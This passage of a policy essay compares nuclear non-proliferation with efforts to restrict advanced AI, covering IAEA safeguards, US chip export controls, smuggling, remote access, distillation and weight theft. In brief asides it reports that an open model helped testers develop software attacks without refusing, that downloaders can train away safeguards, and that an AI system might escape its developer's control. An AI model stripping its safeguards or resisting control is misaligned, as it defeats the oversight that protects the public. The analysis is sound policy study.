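The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty covers the first and third parts but has no rules on when the five nuclear powers it recognizes may use their weapons. Norms on use developed outside the treaty. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Such norms are easier to keep in a small group because few countries could be responsible for a violation.

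Inspections are unequal as well. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material, while the five recognised powers choose which civilian facilities to open to inspectors. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept checks only on particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five powers could therefore support the treaty without letting foreigners into their weapons plants.

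Non-proliferation is easier to arrange than other international controls, partly because powerful countries like rules that preserve their lead. They can also restrict exports without the buyers' consent. Tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than watching what happens inside a country. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did.

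### What the inspectors measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Its inspectors work much like auditors. A country declares how much nuclear material it has, and they weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. They then compare what they find with what the records imply:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

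The result is rarely exactly zero, because measurements have errors. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, its records could be off by 80 kilograms even if no one has stolen any.

The IAEA judges how much a discrepancy matters by using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. It also sets a goal for how soon inspectors should notice if that amount goes missing. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that this detection time should roughly match the time a country would need to turn the material into bomb components.

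| Material | Significant quantity | Approximate time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | One to three weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same amounts | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

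Uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, so about 141 kilograms of natural uranium contain one kilogram of it. Fuel for a power station is often enriched to around 4.5%, at which point the same kilogram is in only 22 kilograms of uranium. At 60% it is in 1.7 kilograms, and at the 90% typical of weapons it is in 1.1. Most of the unwanted material is therefore gone by the time a plant has made ordinary reactor fuel, and going from 60% to 90% removes only about half a kilogram more. This makes enrichment an unusually clear case of dual use, and a generous offer of civilian technology in exchange for restrictions can undermine those restrictions.

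Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to act, so the time to notice it plus the time to respond must be shorter than the time to build the weapon. The inspection schedule for highly enriched uranium barely meets this condition, even in theory. A country that had secretly prepared everything else could divert its uranium the day after an inspection and finish the weapon components before the inspectors returned a month later.

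It is safer to keep countries from holding such material at all. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, measured as the gas that enrichment machines process. American officials estimated that these and other limits increased the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

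### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him some reason to describe a frightening alternative, but others also expected the weapons to spread quickly.

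Several countries gave up nuclear weapons or programmes to develop them. Sweden gave up its weapons research around the time it joined the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan ended their programmes under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil, which had competed with each other, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet weapons on their soil to Russia, and Libya abandoned its programme in 2003.

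India exposed a weakness in the bargain in 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. Pakistan, India's rival, built its own enrichment plant with designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

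India and Pakistan did not break the treaty, because neither had signed it. Iraq had signed, but in the 1980s its scientists worked on a bomb in buildings that inspectors did not see. The inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre during that time and found the declared material in order. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up an "Additional Protocol" that gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but members can refuse it.

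North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium. A deal with the United States froze its reactors for some years, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea is the treaty's clearest failure, although monitoring worked fairly well in the early stages. Other countries knew about the violation for more than a decade but could not agree on a way to stop it without unacceptable consequences.

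An opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear facilities in 2002. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA then found violations and reported them to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions, and how negotiations led to the 2015 agreement. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran at first continued to comply but later exceeded the agreement's limits. The IAEA could do little about either decision because it reports violations but has no power to punish them.

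### Why did so few countries build the bomb?

Widespread compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker evidence that the treaty worked than it seems, because a country that does not want nuclear weapons loses little by joining. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tries to correct for this and still finds that members were substantially less likely to seek nuclear weapons. However, a statistical correction can't capture everything that governments privately intend, and there are at least four other explanations for why nuclear weapons did not spread further.

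Security guarantees can remove a country's motive to build nuclear weapons. Japan and West Germany had the skills to build them, but the United States had promised to defend both countries. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain made Ukraine a weaker promise, that they would respect its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the nuclear weapons it gave up, so keeping them might not have protected it, but other governments may still conclude that disarming was a mistake.

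Coercion often worked alongside protection. In the 1970s the United States warned South Korea that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would put their alliance at risk, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. The superpowers also cooperated. In 1977 the Soviet Union spotted a South African nuclear test site by satellite and told the United States, and both pressed South Africa not to test. South Africa closed the site but went on building bombs.

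Building a bomb is also hard. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated in 2012 that successful programmes took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about 17 if they began later. The science had become better known by then, so difficulty alone cannot explain the slowdown. Hymans mostly blames bad management in authoritarian states, but export controls and the need for secrecy probably contributed too.

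Norms and domestic politics seem to have mattered most for countries like Sweden, which was rich, skilled and outside any formal alliance. Some governments also wanted foreign trade and investment more than they wanted a nuclear weapon that might deprive them of both.

These explanations overlap, but pressure and protection from the great powers seem to have mattered most for the countries that were seriously tempted to acquire nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the historian Francis Gavin, who argues that the United States gave non-proliferation as much priority as rebuilding Europe or balancing Soviet power. A new treaty with similar wording would probably achieve much less without that kind of commitment.

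### How such regimes decay

Export controls are financially costly for both the countries that cannot buy and the companies that cannot sell. During the Cold War, Western countries ran a strict system through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began in 1949. CoCom kept lists of goods with military uses, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc.

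Companies tried to get around CoCom even while the Soviet threat was obvious. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines suitable for making quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine described them as simpler models in its export papers, and a Norwegian company supplied the controllers.

After the Cold War, the case for so many restrictions looked much weaker. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its members, now 42, still agree on lists of sensitive goods and exchange information, but each decides for itself what to export, and none can veto another's sales. Russia, whose access to technology CoCom had been set up to restrict, was a founding member. Changes to the lists require consensus, so Russia can block them, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that it has done so. Some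 members have responded by coordinating controls on newer technologies outside the arrangement.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call Wassenaar weaker than CoCom but also say it is generally regarded as very successful. Both can be true, since Wassenaar has a more modest aim and covers many more suppliers. More broadly, they argue that a non-proliferation regime may need more maintenance as the danger seems to shrink, because success makes the restrictions look unnecessary.

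Great powers also make exceptions for their friends. From 1969 the United States tolerated Israel's undeclared arsenal. In the 1980s it kept sending aid to Pakistan, whose help it needed against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. In 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, still outside the treaty. Bringing India's civilian reactors under inspection was arguably worthwhile, but the exemption gave India many of the benefits that other countries had earned by renouncing the bomb. The treatment of South Korea and Taiwan shows that great powers can also be strict with their friends, at least when they care enough.

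Monitoring is the remaining weak point. Inspectors were good at counting what governments showed them but much worse at finding what governments hid. South Africa's test site was discovered in 1977, so Emery-Xu and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the country developed its weapons "entirely undetected". But foreign governments did not know how many bombs it had until it told them. Iraq's hidden work and Iran's secret plants were similar monitoring failures.

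### The regime in 2026

Members of the treaty meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

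The treaty remains in force whether or not these conferences reach agreement, and members still expressed general support for it. The behaviour of the five recognised nuclear powers may be more worrying. They disagreed bitterly about one another's arsenals, but according to Flatoff and Kimball they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for progress on disarmament had reason to feel cheated.

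New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the limits for another year. Russia then said it would respect them as long as the United States did. In November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

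Inspections are in the worst condition in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned to those sites since. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That is about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10 to 11 significant quantities. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by November 2026 the stockpile had gone 17 months without a check.

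The IAEA has never inspected one Iranian enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the quarter before its November meeting, the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

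Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the American president threatens further attacks, and it worries that information about its programme could leak. The Western powers answer that nothing technical prevents access, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, says that Iran is legally obliged to grant it. Iran's refusal makes it harder to trust, but its fear has some basis, because a list of nuclear sites is useful to an attacker as well as an inspector. If inspected countries come to expect attacks, they will be less willing to disclose what they have. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions.

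### When another bomb adds little

Non-proliferation leaves countries that already have a weapon free to keep competing, so it can make the world safe only if they eventually have little to gain from competing further. Emery-Xu and colleagues think nuclear weapons met this condition once countries had a secure second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate even after a surprise attack. Countries usually get this ability by putting missiles on submarines, because an attacker cannot easily find all the submarines.

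Suppose that each weapon has a probability s of surviving a surprise attack, independently of the others. A country with n weapons then keeps at least one with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each weapon has a 10% chance of surviving an attack, a country with ten weapons has a 65% chance that at least one survives. With fifty weapons the chance is 99.5%, and ten more add only about 0.3 percentage points. A country may want more than one survivor, which raises the number it needs, but the gain from each extra weapon still eventually becomes very small. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these diminishing gains made it possible for the superpowers to agree on limits. The NPT helped by reducing the number of other nuclear powers each had to plan against.

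The levelling off in the benefit of extra weapons took a long time to have any effect. The American stockpile passed 30,000 warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one later grew even larger, partly because each side wanted to be able to destroy the other's weapons. Extra weapons can also become more valuable again. If better sensors reduced each weapon's chance of surviving an attack to 1%, a country with fifty weapons would have only a 39% chance of keeping at least one, and it would need more than 500 to get back to 99.5%. A new rival can have a similar effect, and American officials now cite China's growing arsenal. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, Washington and Moscow both seem ready to deploy more weapons.

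Nobody knows whether the gains from more powerful AI will level off. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a hopeful case in which developers learn to make one class of advanced systems do what its creators intend. Countries with such systems might then see little point in building a more dangerous kind for a modest improvement, and limiting AI to a few countries could be enough to prevent a catastrophe. But if a riskier system always brings a worthwhile advantage, limiting AI to a few countries only delays the catastrophe. For example, if each country ran a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every year, ten countries would have a 99% chance of causing one within 50 years, and two would have a 63% chance. If each country's risk instead started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk from two countries would never exceed about 4%.

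## Can advanced AI be kept to a few countries?

Governments that want to keep the most powerful AI to a few countries have focused on chips, much as the nuclear powers focused on enrichment plants and reactor fuel. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best chips from China. China now has far less computing power than the United States, yet its best models have usually been less than a year behind, because much of what makes a model good can spread without chip exports.

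### Who controls the chokepoints

A few companies, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, dominate each stage of making an AI chip.

| Stage | What happens | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Engineers lay out billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Domestic tools do only part of the job for the most advanced chips |
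| Lithography | A machine projects the circuit pattern onto silicon with light | ASML (Netherlands) | Older ASML machines only |
| Fabrication | A factory builds up the chip layer by layer | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) | SMIC, several years behind |
| Memory | Stacks of high-bandwidth memory feed data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Production is at an early stage |

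Lithography, the step that prints circuits onto chips with light, is the tightest bottleneck in making advanced chips. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer circuits. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch government has never let the company sell one to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses light of 193 nanometres. It can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip.

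Memory has become almost as serious a constraint. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia, the leading American AI chip designer, has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's Huawei in 2026. That gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power. Even if Huawei added smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

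The United States can restrict chip sales by foreign companies as well as American ones, because nearly all chip factories use American software or equipment. A factory in Taiwan, for example, needs American permission to make certain chips for Chinese customers. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as an example of one country imposing non-proliferation alone, though they doubt it will work as well once others develop their own design software. The Commerce Department wrote the export rules under powers separate from the Chips Act, to which they attribute the controls. That law mainly subsidises American factories.

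### Four years of changing rules

The first US export rules on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market with the same processing power but slower connections. In October 2023, the Commerce Department removed connection speed from the criteria.

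US export controls now use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The October 2023 rules set the main limit at 4,800, with a lower limit for chips that have high performance relative to their area.

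| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Blocked in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Considered case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Restricted, with a statutory ban before Congress |

The H20 was another chip for the Chinese market, slow enough to stay under the limit but with fast memory that made it good at running trained models. When the Trump administration allowed its sale again, it asked for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia still sold none in China that quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

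Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and pay for Nvidia's research. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In 2025, Beijing itself discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips to help domestic suppliers.

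A Chinese company can rent American chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet without importing any. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the latest rule should stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments this way. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

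Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a large customer between them. Those already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned projects.

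Congress wants to go further. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures. One would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. Another would make companies track their chips. A third, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. A former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) says that legislators softened the act but that it would still block several important tools China can buy today.

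Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. The Business Times reports that a similar attempt failed in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got the Gain AI Act removed (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). China objected to the current bills in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

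### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly online advertisements, a few court cases and journalists' interviews with dealers. A recent American indictment alleges that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped divert Nvidia's technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

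Chinese companies have found it easier to rent computing power overseas than to smuggle chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. That suggests the November rule could matter a great deal if the United States can enforce it. But a supplier needs a licence only if it knows who the customer is, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the controls cannot work properly unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

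Chinese chips are also becoming more widely used. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running several popular models and starting to appear in training. Running a finished model is easier than training one because a fairly small group of chips can answer each request. Training a leading model requires tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and one unreliable part can delay the rest. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

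### Far fewer chips, slightly weaker models

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite pictures and company disclosures that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. In November 2026 Epoch AI put this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

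China has plenty of electricity but too few chips, and the chips it makes are less efficient. Horinger has about 170 megawatts for its computers, 18% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in September, and it gets only about 40% as much computing from each watt as Colossus 2 does. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest single site had about 80,000 H100s in August 2024, so Horinger is two years behind on this measure.

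Chinese models are close behind American ones. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. American government testers put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, beat the best American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But CAISI, the American testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute found it well behind at exploiting security flaws. CAISI warns that this result is less certain than its others because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

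Estimates from late 2026 differ even more. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. In December, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) notes that this 18-point gap had been only 4 points in January.

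Part of the increase comes from a change in the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model must complete on its own. Developers cannot prepare for unpublished questions as easily, so the new version is probably the better guide. Even on that version, the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in just over a month, as American companies released a series of new models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects Chinese models to end up as much as nine months behind.

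The gap between Chinese and American developers is smaller than a rough calculation based on computing power would suggest. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer with 7% of the leader's computing power that caught up only by waiting for requirements to fall would need 3.8 halvings, or about 31 months. The actual lag has averaged seven months. Chinese engineers are very good at saving computing power, they can read published American research, and American companies use much of their own capacity to serve customers. Chinese developers have also learned directly from American models.

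The chip shortage still matters when the models are nearly equal. A country with a fourteenth as many chips can run only about a fourteenth as many copies of a model, which limits how many people, companies or military units can use it at once. Huxiu also cites an estimate that one leading American developer has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. If AI systems increasingly do the research that produces the next model, a shortage of chips will slow that research too. Export controls may therefore do more to limit how widely a country can use advanced AI than to stop it from building an impressive model.

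### Ways for a model to spread

Stealing a uranium centrifuge design saved Pakistan time, but the country still had to build the plant. By contrast, a person who obtains a finished AI model can use it almost at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive and can run on one server with eight H100 GPUs.

The simplest way such a model can spread is if its owner publishes it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so a policy that keeps American models out of China does little to keep similar abilities from everyone else. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped testers develop attacks on software without refusing.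 Even if its developer had built in better safeguards, people who downloaded the model could have trained it to ignore them.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same skills from scratch. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper versions. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

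On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Reuters quotes an American official who calls distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one of several reasons.

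The second view seems more likely. Distillation can transfer a skill visible in a model's answers, but it does not provide chips, reliable training software or experienced engineers. It also works badly for skills the stronger model refuses to demonstrate. That may be why Kimi K3 did better at ordinary coding than at hacking, since American companies block many hacking requests. Refusals and checks on new accounts can slow distillation, though they also inconvenience honest customers.

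Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including whatever its owner trained it not to reveal. Copying a 500-gigabyte file of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, identifies 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit Chinese firms. He took technical documents, not a model, but a determined insider could presumably take both.

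American export law no longer has a special category for model files. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 for the most powerful closed models, but the November 2026 rule formally abolished it, along with most of the wider scheme. Companies still have commercial reasons to protect their models from theft.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not letting foreigners use it through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public and offer simplified licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that companies could still export most AI technology freely. But even a simplified licence would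 let the government hold back a powerful open-weight model, which American controls cannot do.

Advanced AI also spreads, though more slowly, as the computing power needed to train it falls, and no agency can stop this. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years. A training run that takes 10²⁶ operations now would then take about 1.6 × 10²⁴. To keep the same ability out of reach, governments would have to restrict steadily weaker chips and smaller data centres, until they were interfering with ordinary business computing.

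### Does AI meet the conditions for non-proliferation?

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the case for NPT+, their model of restricted spread, rules of use and shared benefits, depends on three questions about AI. In 2024 they thought none of these questions could be answered, but there is now some evidence on each.

Whether advanced AI can be kept to a few countries depends partly on whether people elsewhere can enjoy its benefits without receiving the technology or its dangerous inputs. AI looks better suited to this than nuclear energy, since a hospital in Kenya can use a model that runs in Virginia without having a copy of it. Wasil and colleagues found that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies both attract members by offering help with peaceful uses, and online access to AI would be a cheap way to do the same. However, competitors can train their own models on the answers a company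 sells, a practice called distillation, so the more generously a country shares its AI, the more easily others can copy it. Dangerous training runs also use the same chips as ordinary commercial work, which makes it costly to deny them to a whole country.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also ask whether AI will lead to weapons against which there is no defence. If it does, they think non-proliferation is probably essential, especially if a few people could use such a weapon by themselves. Software attacks may be manageable, because defenders who get a flaw-finding model a few months before criminals can repair their systems first. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos followed this reasoning. Biology is more worrying, because a new germ could spread around the world in weeks, whereas even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed very quickly, took most of a year.

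The reward for taking risks eventually shrank for nuclear weapons, but so far there is little sign that it will shrink as AI improves. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own model has risen from less than 1% to 26%. If that work makes the next model better at research, a lead could become more valuable with each generation, whereas having an extra nuclear warhead did not help to design the next one.

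On this evidence, AI only partly meets the three conditions. Restrictions can probably delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some months, and they can keep very large computing projects to a few countries for longer. No evidence so far suggests that they can keep a given level of ability to a few countries for decades.

### The race inside the club

Even if advanced AI could be kept entirely within the leading countries, the companies there would still compete with each other. On 8 December 2026, all ten of the top models on the Artificial Analysis index came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, how cautious the leading team can be depends on how far ahead it is of the second-placed team. For each of these companies, the closest rival is probably in the same country. Export controls do not make it easier for Anthropic to spend an extra month on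 testing when OpenAI is about to release a model.

The break-ins of 2026 also involved models that belonged to American companies and ran on American chips, so no export rule could have prevented them.

Supporters of export controls often argue, reasonably, that a secure lead over China could still help indirectly, because the American government could slow its own companies without fear of being overtaken. But this helps only if the government uses the extra time to make AI safer. While the controls were in force, the United States chose a voluntary accord and voluntary testing over binding safety rules. The controls could also push China to take more risks, as Emery-Xu and colleagues warn, without making American AI safer.

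### Resilience instead of restriction

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that resilience is the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. A resilient society expects some dangerous models to spread and prepares to limit the harm. It repairs software quickly, screens orders for synthetic DNA, and keeps hospitals and power stations running when their computers fail.

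In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor criticised non-proliferation more directly. They consider it very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training falls every year. They also think it can increase the danger, because if everyone depends on a few powerful models, one flaw affects everyone, and fewer people gain experience in defending against misuse.

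Much of this is convincing, and a country can also build resilience without anybody else's agreement. Faster software repairs protect a hospital whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Making hospitals safer also does not cause a country to fall behind in AI, so competition undermines resilience much less than it undermines limits on development.

But building resilience takes time, which restrictions can provide. A hospital needs months to replace old equipment, so a four-month delay before a new hacking ability becomes freely available is useful if people spend it preparing. Some harms may also be too fast or too severe to absorb. Better air filters and stocks of masks would reduce the damage from an engineered pathogen, but few people would accept them as a reason to publish a model that could help design one. Resilience may also be inadequate against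 a system that escapes its developer's control and works against attempts to stop it. Restriction and resilience conflict mainly when a restriction keeps good tools from defenders as well as attackers.

### Who would be left outside?

Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that NPT+ would divide the world into countries with advanced AI and countries without it, and would strengthen the position of the great powers. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, a Malaysian company that wants to build a large data centre in Malaysia may have to wait for an American licence, while an American company building one there may only have to report its shipments. Malaysia has no vote on the rule, and no treaty promises it anything in return.

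Defenders of restriction can answer that the inequality exists anyway. Few countries could afford to train a leading model even if anyone could buy the chips, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect economies of scale in AI to keep small countries dependent whether or not the law restricts access. They also argue that a formal promise to share the benefits could persuade some countries to drop out of the AI race, which would make the race safer for everybody.

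That reply is only partly satisfactory. A country that is behind for lack of money can catch up by investing, but investment cannot overcome a legal ban. A country that provides access through its own servers can also easily withdraw it in a dispute, so a promise of benefits would need some guarantee against this. Without one, outsiders have good reason to prefer an open-weight model that they can keep. In 2026 they can download a Chinese one that is a few months behind the best, and each country that does so needs the club's approval less.

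## Will the leading powers accept verified limits on themselves?

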